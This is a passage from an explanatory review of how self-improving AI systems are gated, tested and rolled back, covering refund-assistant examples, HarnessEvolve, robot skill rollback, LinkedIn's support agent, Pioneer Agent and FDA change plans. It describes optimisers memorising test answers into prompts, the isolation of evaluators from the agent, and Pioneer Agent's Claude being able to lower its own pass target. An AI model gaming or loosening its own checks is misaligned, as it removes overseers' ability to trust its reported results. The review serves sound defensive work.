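A tolerance on the total nearly eliminates false alarms but gives almost no protection to any particular case. Rerunning failures takes about four extra runs and protects each case from breaking completely. It is less effective when a case has become unreliable, and running everything three times helps only a little with that.

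It therefore makes sense to reserve hard blocks for severe cases and set a tolerance for the others within each category. An operator can also run SAGE's exact paired test on the old cases alone, so that new repairs can't hide losses on them.

A hard block only works if the assistant passes the severe cases very reliably. If the refund assistant has 20 of them and each runs three times, a 99% success rate per run means that all 60 runs will pass only 55% of the time. The company should respond by fixing the assistant rather than relaxing the test, because an assistant that skips the identity check on one request in a hundred is already faulty. It can move the rule out of the prompt and into the refund tool, so that the tool refuses to pay until the identity check has succeeded. The case will then pass every time unless somebody breaks the tool.

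Before adding a case to the suite, the operator should run the incumbent on it perhaps 20 times and record the result. A case that passes 14 of 20 runs is not yet a repaired failure and can't serve as a hard block. It can still show a trend, although distinguishing a true pass rate of 70% from one of 50% takes about 70 runs of each version.

### Keeping the optimiser away from the tests

Any optimiser may memorise the cases it can see, like the one that fits its prompt to 200 saved refund tickets. *HarnessEvolve* (Jiang, Chu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system built at Huawei whose optimiser studies failed questions together with their correct answers, so it could paste both into the agent's instructions.

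A separate gate agent therefore inspects each edit before any performance test. It gives the edit a leakage score from 0 to 1, based on how far it copies failed questions and their answers, and rejects anything above 0.8. It also rejects a file if the optimiser has added more than five worked examples. The optimiser gets the reason for the rejection and up to three chances to revise the edit. On a set of questions about telecoms networks, removing these checks cut accuracy on unseen questions from 86.9% to 80.1%. This result comes from one model on one benchmark, but a drop is what one would expect. The threshold looks generous, since an edit that scores 0.75 still passes.

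HarnessEvolve's performance gate requires a candidate only to match the latest accepted version on the current batch of 40 questions, although its description calls for an improvement. The candidate must also lose no more than 2.5 points, or one question, on each of the previous two batches. The gate doesn't retest older batches, and it always compares the candidate with the latest accepted version, so small losses can accumulate. ESCROW prevents this by using a fixed baseline. HarnessEvolve limits the losses by choosing the version that scores best on a separate validation set at the end of each pass through the data.

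The optimiser must also be unable to change how the gate scores it. In the Self-Healing Harness, the agent's tools give it no access to the evaluator, the gate, the stored cases or the record of past decisions. *Sage-Evolve-Preview* (2026) applies the same restriction to an agent that runs experiments to improve a language model. When the agent keeps making the same mistake, the system may edit its prompts, tools or memory rules after replaying the failure and earlier successes. It may add harder tests to guide its work, but it can't change the original benchmark, the evaluator or the gates. Both designs assume that the software enforces these limits, which protects the tests much better than a prompt telling the agent to leave them alone.

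An isolated evaluator can still be wrong, so people need to be able to correct it. While developing their harness, Tayebati and colleagues found that the LLM judges were marking the agent down for using the harness's own read-only tools. This criticism appeared in 14% of the explanations they sampled, and new guidance cut the share to 0.17%.

Holding cases back helps to expose overfitting. Yu and colleagues divide their shop tasks into 16 that the optimiser uses, 12 for the gate and 86 kept unused until the end. ESCROW takes a smaller precaution within its pool. When it samples old cases for the gate, it leaves out any it has shown to the model rewriting a skill.

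The operator of the refund assistant could write a hidden twin for each important golden case, with a different customer, meal and wording but the same correct outcome. If the assistant passes 98% of the visible cases but only 85% of their twins, the optimiser has probably been overfitting to the visible cases. The operator should then write new cases and keep the list of failed twins out of the optimiser's input.

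### Retiring cases whose answer has changed

A golden case can become wrong when the policy changes. Suppose the food-delivery company decides to refund anything under $20 without an identity check. The case of the $18 cold meal now requires the wrong behaviour, and because it is a hard block, the gate will reject every assistant that follows the new policy. Commey recommends reviewing the reference answers periodically, but a policy change should prompt a review on the same day. If every case records the policy clause it tests, the operator can search for the affected cases. ESCROW links each skill to its source clause and turns policy amendments into new cases, so an amendment could also flag old cases for review.

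A person should decide whether to retire a case, because an optimiser with that power could pass by retiring the cases it fails. The operator should keep the old case, with the date and reason it was retired, and in this example replace it with two new ones, a refund of $18 that needs no check and a refund of $25 that does. The old case also matters for rollback. If the company restores last month's assistant, it will fail the new $18 case, and the operator needs to know this before customers find out.

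Age and a long record of passing are poor reasons to retire a test case. A test that has passed for a year may be checking a fix that still works, and an engineer who thinks the test is obsolete may be wrong, as Anthropic's engineers were about the December workaround. If the suite becomes too expensive, the operator can run such cases less often and run them all again for a new model or a major prompt change.

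## Robot skill upgrades: testing before release and rollback after it

No test suite catches every fault before release, so a controller also needs a way to restore an earlier version. Two papers measure how well automatic rollback works on simulated robots. The robots' skills are learned modules that software retrains and replaces without changing the rest of the robot, much as a controller might replace a prompt without changing the tools.

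### What a rollback needs

In *Governed Capability Evolution*, Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026) built a system that manages new versions of a robot's object-handling skills. Its registry keeps every version along with its dependencies, permissions, intended environments, test history and rollback instructions, but the robot's planner can call only the active versions. For the refund assistant, a registry entry would hold the whole configuration, the test results that showed it worked, and the dates it served customers.

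A saved version is useful only if it still runs, so before activating a candidate, the system checks that it can reload the old version and that its monitors can still detect known kinds of failure. A candidate that would be hard to undo gets a restricted release or a human review, even if it scores well. For example, if a new version of the refund assistant comes with a new refund tool and the company deletes the old tool on release day, the company can't roll back, because the old prompt still calls the deleted tool. Running the old configuration on a few tickets before the release would expose the problem.

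Rollback also needs a trigger. After each release, the system compares the robot's behaviour with the expected behaviour, then keeps the new version running, restricts it, calls a person or rolls back. A restriction may be enough; for example, the food-delivery company could let a new version it has doubts about answer questions about late orders while the old one handles refunds.

Qin and colleagues tested the system over six rounds of upgrades with 15 random seeds (a seed fixes the random choices in a run). When every upgrade was released immediately, task success was 72.9%, but by the last round 60% of activations were unsafe. With all the checks in place, task success was 67.4% and no activation was unsafe. Some of the upgrades were deliberately made faulty, so the 60% is not an estimate of how often ordinary upgrades fail.

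Isolated tests missed 40% of the regressions. The missed ones appeared only in shadow deployment, where the new version receives the same live inputs as the current one but does not control the robot.

When a skill drifted after release, rollback succeeded in 79.8% of cases. Keeping a second old version in reserve would cut the failure rate from about 20% to about 4% if the two versions failed independently, but whatever breaks one old version will often break the other.

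*Evolving Skill Modules under a Fixed Planner* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026), a second paper from the same group, explains why an old version can fail. Restoring ordinary software returns it to a state known to work, but restoring a learned skill returns only its parameters, and how well they work depends on surroundings that may have changed since training. An old version of the refund assistant could fail for the same reason if customers now buy groceries or a tool returns its results in a new format. The operator should test the old version on recent cases before restoring it or, in an emergency, immediately afterwards.

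### A gate and a rollback trigger on the same faults

In the second paper, two simulated robot arms learn to put a peg in a hole. Qin and colleagues ran 13 rounds of retraining with each of four random seeds. In three rounds of each run, they damaged the newly trained skill by adding random noise to its parameters, for 12 faults in all. They compared three release policies using the simulator's reward, which scores progress on the task.

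| Policy | Faults stopped | Average drop in reward when a fault arrived | Action without a planted fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release everything | None | 14.5% | None |
| Reject a candidate whose reward is more than 10% below the incumbent's | 12 of 12, before release | None | Rejected 22.5% of candidates |
| Release everything, then restore the previous version if reward falls more than 15% below the median of the last three rounds | 9 of 12, after release | 17.6% | No rollbacks |

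The gate's perfect record means little, because Qin and colleagues made the faults large enough to be caught. The limit was 10% below the incumbent's score, so a fault that lowered the score by 8% would have passed. In testing, the damaged skills scored 16.0 to 36.4% below the incumbent, and the researchers acknowledge that this nearly guarantees the result.

The rejection rate is more informative. It was 0%, 0%, 40% and 50% in the four runs, or about nine of 40 candidates. Some of those rejections were probably right, since ordinary retraining can make a skill worse even without a planted fault. The gate also needed 60 test episodes per round, 30 for each version.

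Rollback did not speed up recovery. With or without it, reward returned to normal after about 0.9 rounds on average, because the next round of training usually repaired the damage. Each module also had a built-in rule for returning to its own best earlier version. The one exception was a fault under the release-everything policy, which the robot had not recovered from by the end of the measurement window. A bad line in a prompt, however, stays until somebody removes it, so rollback should be more useful for prompts.

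Rollback in the experiment was also incomplete. It restored a module's parameters but not the record of its best score, so later comparisons could use the score of a version that had been removed. Similarly, a controller that restores Monday's prompt but keeps Wednesday's score as the baseline will judge the next candidate against the wrong version.

Qin and colleagues conclude that a gate should come first, with rollback behind it, although they did not test the two together. The reason is exposure, since a rollback cannot begin until users have met the fault:

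users harmed = requests per day × days until rollback × added failure rate

Suppose the refund assistant handles 500 requests a day and a bad edit raises its failure rate by 12 percentage points. If the rollback takes two days, the edit harms 120 customers. A gate that catches the edit before release prevents that harm, but it also delays or rejects some good changes.

### Faults that the trigger misses

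All three missed faults occurred in the same run. The trigger compares reward with the median of the previous three rounds, and by that measure the faults lowered reward by 9.5%, 6.0% and 13.4%, all within the 15% tolerance. Measured against the mean of those rounds, the third drop was 19.2%, which is above the tolerance.

Qin and colleagues then tried the trigger on faults of different sizes, with 12 tests at each size. They measured the added noise as a multiple of the normal spread of the parameters.

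| Added noise | Average drop in reward, lowest and highest run | Rollbacks triggered |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −10.3% and −0.5% (reward rose) | 0 of 12 |
| 0.2 | 1.1% and 12.7% | 0 of 12 |
| 0.35 | 10.9% and 21.7% | 5 of 12 |
| 0.5 | 17.7% and 27.5% | 11 of 12 |

The trigger never fired on an undamaged skill, but with only 12 tests the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 22%.

A baseline taken from the last three rounds also gives the controller only two rounds to catch a persistent fault. By the third round after the fault, two of the three scores come from the faulty version, so the median does too and the trigger doesn't fire. A gradual decline can go undetected throughout. If reward falls by 7% every round, each score is only 13.5% below the median, yet after ten rounds the reward has halved. A fixed reference score, which Target's MOSS monitor also needs, avoids both problems.

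The threshold also has to suit the sample size. If the refund assistant normally handles 80% of conversations correctly and the operator applies the same 15% rule to a daily sample of 100 conversations, chance alone would trigger a rollback about once every seven months. With a daily sample of 30, it would do so about once every two weeks.

A trigger must measure whether the system still does its job, as well as whether it breaks rules. Qin and colleagues built a safety filter for their robots and judged it by counting violations. On five of six tasks, the filter removed 98 to 100% of violations, mostly by cancelling the robot's movements, because a forbidden zone lay across the middle of the workspace. Across the six tasks, it discarded between 75 and 100% of actions, and the robot completed nothing. Without the filter, the robot had succeeded on only one task, in one episode out of 50,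 so the discarded actions are better evidence that the filter stopped it from doing its job. A trigger that counted only unauthorised refunds would likewise fail to detect an assistant that refused every refund.

### Retrain, alert or roll back

*Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (Sadeghian, Shafaei and colleagues, 2026) describes a controller that chooses among three responses to a falling score, one of which is restoring an old version. It manages models that classify a stream of records, for example by predicting whether each flight will be delayed, and it receives the correct answers later. The controller is always in one of five states.

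| State | What happens | How it ends |
|---|---|---|
| Serving | The current model answers everything | The controller retrains |
| First canary | The new model answers 20% of requests | After 300 of its answers have been checked, it advances or the controller rolls back |
| Second canary | The new model answers everything while the old one runs in the background | After 600 checked answers, the controller promotes it or returns to the old model |
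| Soft hold | The old model is back after the new one did badly, and retraining is blocked | After 1,500 records, or sooner if accuracy collapses |
| Hard hold | The old model is back because the input data were corrupt, and retraining is blocked | After 200 clean records in a row, or 5,000 records in all |

The controller retrains only if a detector has reported drift, correct answers are available for at least 70% of the training window, and accuracy has fallen by at least 5 points. If a detector has reported drift but either of the other conditions isn't met, the controller keeps the current model and alerts a person. It also sends an alert when accuracy falls without a drift report.

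During the canary stages, the controller rolls back if the new model is more than 3 points less accurate than the old one, does worse than always guessing the commonest answer, or is receiving corrupt data. To be promoted, the new model must also pass a paired test:

(w − l) / √(w + l) ≥ 1

As in SAGE, w counts fixes and l counts breaks. The standard is looser, equivalent to a significance level of about 16%. The refund candidate with eight fixes and two breaks scores 1.9 and passes. The candidate with 26 fixes and 20 breaks scores 0.9, so the controller would keep the old version.

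#### When the three-way choice paid off

Sadeghian and colleagues compared this controller with simpler policies on 13 streams of records, five of which contained planted drift or corruption. They scored each policy by counting its correct predictions and subtracting a penalty for each retraining, alert and rollback. When the penalty for retraining was no larger than the loss from one wrong prediction, the best score on every stream went to a simpler policy that retrained either on a fixed schedule or at every drift alarm.

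Removing the canary stages and rollback improved the three-way controller's result on 11 of the 13 streams. Adding them to the policy that retrained at every alarm worsened its result, also on 11 streams. The canary rejected many new models that would have helped, with as many as 57 rollbacks per run on one stream. When retraining takes so few resources, a bad model does limited damage because another soon replaces it.

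Rollback did not help even in the case designed for it. On a stream of flight records with subtle corruption, the controller rolled back about nine times per run but made about 25,800 fewer correct predictions (nearly 5% of the stream) than the policy that retrained at every alarm. This was probably in part because the controller started training as soon as it had 70% of the usual answers, so its new models learned from less data.

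The three-way choice did better when each retraining was counted as equal to many wrong predictions. On four streams, it beat both retraining policies and doing nothing, but only when that number was within a certain range. The widest range ran from 162 to 1,984 wrong predictions per retraining, and the lowest began at 41. On the other nine streams, it had no range in which it clearly beat all three.

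Suppose revising and testing the refund prompt costs $350. If a mishandled ticket costs $20, a revision costs as much as about 18 errors. That ratio is below all four ranges, which favours frequent revision. If a mishandled ticket costs $1, the ratio is 350, which is inside all four. These ranges come from small classifiers, so an operator can't use them as limits for prompts, but the ratio is worth calculating before building a complicated controller.

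The two kinds of hold are meant to stop a long pause from blocking a repair. They made no measurable difference in the planned test. Sadeghian and colleagues then built a stream in which corrupt data caused a rollback and real drift soon followed. The hard hold ended 146 records before the drift began, while a fixed pause of 5,000 records was still blocking retraining in all 30 runs and lowered accuracy by 4.5 points. Because they designed the stream to produce this effect, the result shows what can happen but doesn't estimate the usual benefit.

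The controller can roll back to the previous model only during the canary stages, before it promotes the new one. A fault that takes longer to appear, like the Claude Code bug that appeared only after an idle hour, would stay until the next retraining.

### Choosing a response for a prompt

Rolling back a prompt, like promoting one, is worthwhile only if the replacement would handle today's requests better, and the old version's past score can't show that. Suppose the refund assistant's success rate falls from 90% to 78% in the week after an edit, and the operator runs both versions on 100 recent tickets. If the old version solves 88 and the current one 78, with 14 solved only by the old version and four only by the current one, the difference is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.015) and rollback is the right response. If the old version solves only 79, restoring it would gain almost nothing,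 and the edit is probably not the main cause of the drop.

| What has changed | Effect of restoring the old prompt | Better response |
|---|---|---|
| The operator made a bad edit | Usually removes the fault | Roll back, then repair the edit and test it again |
| Customers ask new kinds of question | Little | Revise the prompt, or alert a person if there are too few known answers to test a revision |
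| The provider has altered the model | Little | Return to a fixed earlier model version if one is available, or revise the prompt for the new one |
| A tool returns corrupt data | None | Repair the tool and block prompt changes until its output is clean |
| The judge has become stricter | None | Recalibrate the judge |

Several of these can happen at once. If customers start asking about groceries in the same week as a bad prompt edit, restoring the old prompt will recover only part of the loss. The controller should not record that rollback as a failure and reverse it.

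Sadeghian and colleagues warn that automatic rollback can silently restore a model that was replaced because of known faults. Before restoring an old prompt, the controller can run it on the golden regression suite and send the operator a list of the repaired failures that would return. If the list includes the skipped identity check, the company might prefer to have human staff handle refunds until it has a better prompt.

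### What restoring a prompt leaves behind

Suppose the refund assistant runs with a faulty prompt for two days before the company restores the old one. In that time, it writes "identity confirmed" in the stored notes of customers whose identity it never checked. After the old prompt is restored, the assistant still reads those notes and skips the check, so the fault continues. If every stored note carries the identifier of the configuration in use when it was written, the operator can find the notes written under the faulty prompt and delete or recheck them.

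Cached answers cause a similar problem if the system saves its replies to common questions, because customers may keep receiving the faulty version's answers after the rollback. The operator can clear the cache, or store the configuration's identifier with each answer so that each version serves only its own answers. Open conversations also need attention, because the faulty version's promises remain in the history and the restored assistant may keep to them.

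Rollback also doesn't reverse actions already taken. If the assistant wrongly paid 120 refunds of $18, the company has lost $2,160 and needs a log that links each payment to the configuration that made it. It may be able to recover some of the money, but it can't unsend an email or take back private information given to the wrong person. Rollback provides less protection when actions are harder to reverse, so changes that affect such actions need stricter release criteria and a smaller first release.

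Finally, if the provider has retired the model that the old prompt was written for, the operator can only run the prompt on a different model. Nobody has tested that combination, so it should go through the same release tests as any other new candidate. As soon as the provider announces a retirement date, the operator can prepare by testing a fallback configuration on a model that will remain available.

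## LinkedIn's support agent and Pioneer Agent: the whole loop at work

Most of the experiments so far test one part of the controller's loop, such as the gate or the rollback trigger. LinkedIn and Fastino Labs, a company that trains small models, have each built a system that runs the loop from the first failure to the repaired version. LinkedIn's system revises the prompts and retrieval settings of a live support agent, while Fastino's changes the weights of small models.

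### How LinkedIn revises its agent

*Self-evolving Agentic Customer Support System at LinkedIn* (Wang, Tu and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that answers members' questions, handles cancellations and sends harder cases to the right human team. LinkedIn keeps versions of the prompts, the retrieval settings, the evaluators and the documents the agent searches. The model, GPT-4o-mini, stays fixed during each round of revision. The agent has no hidden memory between conversations, so a rollback doesn't leave behind false notes like the refund assistant's "identity confirmed".

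The loop begins with telemetry, a record of what the agent did in each conversation. Evaluators score whether an answer is based on the retrieved documents, whether the agent understood the request and used its tools correctly, and whether translations are faithful. Some evaluators are fixed rules and others are LLM judges, which LinkedIn periodically checks against human labels. In a test on 100 chats, the evaluation agreed with human labels 87% of the time when it scored several qualities separately, and 67% when it gave a single overall score.

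A genetic algorithm then writes new prompts. A language model drafts a first set from LinkedIn's business rules. The system scores each draft on test cases and keeps the best few. It blends pairs of these, makes a small change to each result, and scores the new set. After a fixed number of generations, the highest-scoring prompt becomes the candidate.

A prompt that breaks a business rule scores zero or drops out before selection, so higher accuracy can't make up for the violation. This works only if the filter can detect the violation. In the refund story, the instruction to check identity was still in the prompt when the assistant began skipping the check, so a filter that examined only the prompt's text would have let that prompt through.

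The loop usually runs once a week, but new content or a detected regression can start it early. One cycle takes hours to days. A candidate must pass offline regression checks and then a staged rollout, and the system can return to the previous version if the candidate fails. LinkedIn first tries new ways of running the agent in new, low-traffic workflows. *Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale* (2026) describes a similar practice at another large operator, which starts each new version on 1 to 5% of traffic.

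One of LinkedIn's safeguards redirects queries to a pool of content that it knows to be safe, without changing the prompt or the model. LinkedIn used it when bad data got into the index that the agent searches. Restoring an old prompt would not have helped, and rebuilding the index would have taken hours. Redirecting the affected queries cut recovery to minutes.

### What LinkedIn measured

LinkedIn compared the new system with its original agent for two weeks, giving each to half of the users. The other results come from labelled cases or replays of past conversations.

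| Measure | Comparison | New system | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product questions resolved without a human | 33.7% (original agent) | 42.7% | 88,651 live conversations |
| Cancellations completed without a human | 61.9% (original agent) | 66.6% | 40,924 live conversations |
| Cases sent to the right team | 38.2% (original agent) | 68.8% | 356 labelled decisions per version |
| Answers with an unsupported claim | 5.3% (simple retrieval) | Under 0.1% | 100 past interactions, each run several times |
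| Accuracy of the best routing prompt | 66.7% (before evolution) | 73.3% | 30 labelled requests |

The live gains are good evidence that the new agent was better than the old one, but weak evidence that the loop was responsible. The original agent had a handwritten prompt and a fixed retrieval process, and LinkedIn replaced both at once. An engineer might have achieved the same gain by rebuilding the agent once. To test the loop, LinkedIn would have to compare the new agent with a frozen copy of itself over several months. Wang and colleagues also don't report how many candidates the gate promoted, rejected or rolled back, so the case for its reliability rests only on its design.

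The gain on product questions is also smaller than it looks. The share of conversations that the agent did not resolve alone fell by 14%, but users of the new agent had more conversations each (1.33 against 1.20), so the number of unresolved conversations fell by only 8%, from about 28,500 to 26,200.

The groups are also uneven. LinkedIn split users equally between the agents, but the results on product questions cover 35,867 users of the old agent and 34,334 of the new one. Chance would produce so large a gap less than once in 100 million trials. The new agent may have affected which conversations counted as product questions. This doesn't overturn the result, because the gain would still be about 7 points even if all of the roughly 1,500 missing users had ended up with a human.

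The evidence for the genetic algorithm is very weak. The rise from 66.7% to 73.3% is only two more correct answers out of 30 requests, and the system chose the winning prompt based on its score on those same requests.

### Pioneer Agent: finding a fault and retraining the model

*Pioneer Agent* (Atreja, White and colleagues, 2026) describes Fastino's system, in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 directs the retraining of much smaller models. The system starts from records that a person or an automatic judge has marked as passes or failures. Claude groups the failures by cause and sets aside those that training can't fix, such as ambiguous requests. It then writes new inputs to check whether the deployed model has each weakness.

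Corrected failures make up 40 to 60% of the training set. Another 25 to 35% are hard negatives, which resemble a failed case but need a different answer. The remaining 10 to 20% comes from the model's earlier training data, so that it doesn't forget what it already does well. Each retraining starts from the original base model, not the last repaired version, so retraining on the previous dataset undoes a bad repair's effect on the model.

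A candidate must score at least 96% on the failures and may break no more than two cases from a sample of those that used to pass. The two-case limit also applies to the previous round's test set. If a new version scores lower than the last, the system returns to the earlier data and settings before trying anything else, rather than adding more examples to compensate.

The limit of two is stricter with a larger sample. With 198 cases, a candidate that breaks 3% of everything that used to work passes about 6% of the time, and one that breaks 1% passes 68% of the time. Atreja and colleagues argue that performance can never fall from round to round, but the gate allows two losses each time and retests only the latest two sets, so small losses can build up. Claude can also relax the test for changes it proposes, because it may lower the 96% target if it classifies the remaining failures as unfixable.

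#### Two cases in which it stopped

CLINC150 is a public set of requests to a digital assistant. Fastino sent 2,999 of them through its platform to a small model that sorted them into 30 categories, and the model got 453 wrong. In one group of errors, the model mistook 39 flight-status requests for questions about the time, because both often begin with "how long". After retraining on 1,254 examples, it got 450 of the 453 failures right and failed one of 198 cases that it had passed before.

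Atreja and colleagues report this as a rise from 84.9% to 99.3%, but 84.9% is a share of all requests, while 99.3% is a share of the earlier failures. The training set also included corrected versions of those failures, so the score partly measures memorization. Atreja and colleagues give no result on new requests.

Claude then added 17 examples to fix two of the three remaining errors (the third was a mistake in the benchmark's labels). The score fell to 98.5%, a drop of only four cases that could easily be chance, and the system returned to the previous version. Withdrawing the change was still right, because its only purpose was to fix two errors and it produced no net gain.

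In the second case, the system had no deployed model to protect. It trained Llama 3.2-3B to answer ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions. The score rose from 5.3% to 72.6% by the sixth attempt, largely because the model, before training, had written new questions instead of choosing an answer. The system discarded the next five attempts, which scored between 68.7% and 72.4%. The best of these was only 0.2 points behind and may have been just as good, but the system lost nothing by keeping the earlier version.

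#### Damaged training data

In seven simulated deployments, Atreja and colleagues added typing errors, false premises and malicious instructions to benchmark questions. They compared Pioneer Agent with a simple process that retrained on everything, including many wrong answers. On school mathematics problems, one model's score fell from 71.6% to 64.7% under the simple process and rose from 75.9% to 81.2% with Pioneer Agent. The score with Pioneer Agent could not fall, because the system kept the old version whenever a new one scored lower.

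In a better-controlled test, every example had a correct answer. Pioneer Agent scored 72.2% on 572 cases, retraining on everything scored 64.4%, and training on clean questions alone scored 71.2%, so most of the benefit seems to come from leaving out bad examples.

None of Pioneer Agent's results come from real customers, although the paper calls some of them "production" results. In one run, accuracy dropped to 11% because the system had tested the model without its required prompt, an error that would matter in a real deployment. Rerunning the incumbent model under the same conditions would have exposed the error, since its score would have dropped sharply too.

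### Prompts or weights

Wang and colleagues avoided retraining because LinkedIn's support content changes too fast. A prompt or document can change within hours, and an engineer can read exactly what changed and remove a single line to see its effect. Engineers can't inspect a change in a model's weights this way, so a retrained model needs broader regression tests than an edited prompt.

Retraining makes sense when the aim is to replace an expensive model with a cheaper one. At Meituan, Jiang and colleagues found that their own model cut the cost per service order by 70.5% and the median reply time by 27.7%. They still keep the company's policies in the model's input. Their training data mixes failures from several versions of the policies, each judged by the version in force at the time, so that the model learns to follow whatever policy it receives. When the company changes a refund limit,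 for example, it can update the input without retraining the model.

Changing the prompt before retraining is usually sensible. On one of Pioneer Agent's tasks, summarising chats, a more precise prompt improved the result more than any change to the training. If the refund assistant still mishandles a procedure that its prompt explains clearly, the company has a better reason to retrain it.

### Promote, hold or roll back

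LinkedIn doesn't publish its gate's decisions, but *Automated Self-Testing as a Quality Gate* (Maiorano, 2026) lists every decision made by a simpler gate. That gate tested builds of a marketing assistant before their release to customers, over four weeks and 38 runs. The number of test questions grew from 59 to 133.

| Measure | Needed to promote | Lowest or slowest result in 38 runs |
|---|---|---|
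| Tasks completed without a fault | At least 80% | 91.5% |
| Context kept across a conversation | At least 90% | 100% |
| Time within which 95% of replies arrive | Under 15 seconds | 14.6 seconds |
| Safety tests passed | At least 95% | 96% |
| Answers with sources, where needed | At least 80% | 50% |

The gate promotes a build that meets all five limits. If any measure falls below 70% of its target, the gate rejects the build, which Maiorano calls a rollback. It holds any other build for a person to examine. The gate promoted 36 builds, held none and marked two for rollback. Those two were the first two runs, and both failed because only half of the relevant answers cited sources.

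The gate therefore caught one kind of fault, at the very start, and the record gives little evidence of how it would handle others. Builds that faced the same number of questions always got the same safety score, so the score didn't help distinguish them. The gate also doesn't compare a build with its predecessor, so a build that completed 82% of tasks would pass even if the previous one had completed 98%.

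Maiorano's published pseudocode also treats a low reply time as a failure. It would have promoted none of the 38 builds if followed literally, so anyone who copies it should reverse that comparison.

To check the gate's verdicts on individual answers, Maiorano gave 60 cases to two people and an LLM judge without telling them the verdicts. The counts below for the two people are calculated from the published agreement figures.

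| Evaluator | Accepted, of 40 that the gate passed | Accepted, of 20 that the gate failed | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| First person | 34 | 14 | 0.17 |
| Second person | 36 | 18 | 0.00 |
| LLM judge | 31 | 13 | 0.13 |

Kappa measures agreement beyond chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The second person accepted 90% of the answers in both groups, so the gate's results didn't predict that person's judgments. Maiorano points out that 16 of the 20 failures were slow replies and four were routing or measurement failures, none of which were visible in the text. That explains why people accepted answers that failed the gate, but not why they rejected 10 to 15% of the answers that passed. The gate's average success rate of 97.9% is therefore probably too high.

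### Should an agent change itself while it runs?

AWS's *AGENTREL05-BP02 Facilitate reliable adaptation through evaluation-driven improvement cycles* advises operators to validate every change before deployment and not to let agents modify themselves at runtime. Amazon's cloud division gives two reasons: noisy feedback can make an agent worse, and a bad automatic update can reach every user at once. It concedes that runtime changes give faster feedback. (It also sells the testing tools it recommends.)

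This advice still allows automation. LinkedIn's system and Pioneer Agent largely follow it, since both test candidates first. The dispute concerns agents that start using a new instruction before anyone has tested it, as Tayebati and colleagues' agent did on command-line tasks that it could not replay.

The best argument for changing at once is that users suffer while the tests run. Suppose a fault makes the refund assistant fail 60 customers a day, and a tested repair takes two days, which means 120 failures in the meantime. An untested repair might end the fault immediately, but suppose a bad one leaves the fault in place and adds another of the same size. If the company takes a week to notice, then removes the bad repair and begins the tested one, the total is 960 failures. Skipping the test therefore leads to fewer failures on average only if fewer than one attempt in eight goes wrong.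 If the company notices after a day, the total is 240, and the threshold rises to half.

Few operators detect faults that quickly, and changes to a system that already works well often fail, as Pioneer Agent's last attempts did. So AWS's advice is a good default, especially for an agent that can make payments or send private information.

Some runtime changes carry much less risk. LinkedIn switched to safe content quickly because the fallback was ready, and an operator can test such fallbacks in advance. Limiting who receives a change can also reduce risk. *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (2026) suggests that an agent could store a fact about one code repository for use only there and recheck it before each use, while a new tool would need full tests. The paper also warns that a cautious gate may discard useful changes.

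A staged release isn't always possible. *MOSS: Self-Evolution through Source-Level Rewriting in Autonomous Agent Systems*, unrelated to Target's monitor, describes a personal agent that rewrites its own code. Only one copy runs, with the user's sessions and passwords attached, so a canary release would be awkward. The system tests the new code in isolation, asks the user to apply it, and keeps the last working version for a rollback. *Next-Generation Agentic Reinforcement Learning Systems Enable Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) takes a similar position for larger systems. Software may start a revision automatically, but the result should go through replays, regression tests and a canary release.

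### Who approves a release

These systems give people different amounts of control. Jiang and colleagues require a person to approve every release. Maiorano's gate requires a person only when it puts a release on hold, which never happened. Wang and colleagues don't mention anyone approving LinkedIn's releases, though people write the business rules and label the conversations used to keep the judges accurate.

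AWS's guidance, *Prompt and configuration lifecycle management*, relies less on individual approval as an operator's tests improve. Approval steps appear at the third of its five maturity levels. At the fourth, quality measurements control promotion automatically, and at the fifth, the system also rolls back by itself within minutes.

A person who sees only the gate's scores adds little protection. People approved the flattering version of GPT-4o because it scored well. Human approval is more useful for decisions the tests can't settle, such as how much accuracy to give up for speed, and for changes to the tests themselves. If Pioneer Agent's 96% target is out of reach, for example, a person should read the failures that would remain and then decide whether to lower it.

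## Medical devices: changes approved in advance

People can also approve the rules for changing a system instead of approving each change. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) does this for medical devices that contain AI. Makers used to need a separate review for each significant update to a device's model. Now a maker can submit a predetermined change control plan, which describes the changes the maker might release, how it will test each one, and what effects they could have. If the FDA authorises the plan, the maker can release those changes without a new application.

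Congress provided the legal basis for approving changes in advance in December 2022. The law, *Title 21—Food and Drugs § 360e–4* of the U.S. Code, covers devices that need full FDA approval and those that the FDA clears because they are substantially equivalent to a device already on the market (the predicate). The FDA may accept a plan for changes only if the device is safe and effective without them, so a maker can't get an unsafe or ineffective device onto the market by promising to improve it later.

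The FDA issued its latest guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), in August 2025. It replaced the December 2024 edition and recommends the same three-part plan. Brown and Szewczyk (2025), in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, note that the new edition also explains which changes still need a new application. Unlike the statute, the guidance is not binding.

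### The three parts of a plan

The first part of the plan describes the modifications, which must be specific. The second part, the modification protocol, covers data management, retraining, performance tests and the release of updates. The third part, the impact assessment, weighs the benefits and risks of the changes and explains how the maker will reduce the risks. A plan can cover both automatic and manual updates.

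The plan below is a hypothetical example for ContaCT, a program that the FDA authorised in 2018, before the agency had proposed change plans. ContaCT checks brain scans for a blocked large artery, a cause of stroke, and alerts a specialist if it detects a possible blockage. In the maker's study, it flagged 87% of patients with a blockage (its sensitivity) and correctly did not flag 89% of patients without one (its specificity).

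| Part | Possible entry for ContaCT |
|---|---|
| Description of modifications | Retrain the model on more scans, with the same inputs and the same purpose |
| Modification protocol | Test on scans from hospitals that supplied no training data; release only if sensitivity and specificity are each no more than 2 points below the authorised version's |
| Impact assessment | The update may find more strokes but do worse on one make of scanner, so test each make separately |

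The test data in this example follow the FDA's advice that test cases should be independent of the training data and generally come from different sites. This separation serves the same purpose as keeping release cases away from the optimiser.

The maker has to set the acceptance criteria in advance and has to go back to the FDA to change them later. It can't lower the target after a candidate fails, as Claude can in Pioneer Agent. The maker doesn't have to release a planned change, but if it releases one without following the protocol, it will probably need a new application. The FDA would also generally consider the device "adulterated and misbranded", and could seize it or seek an injunction.

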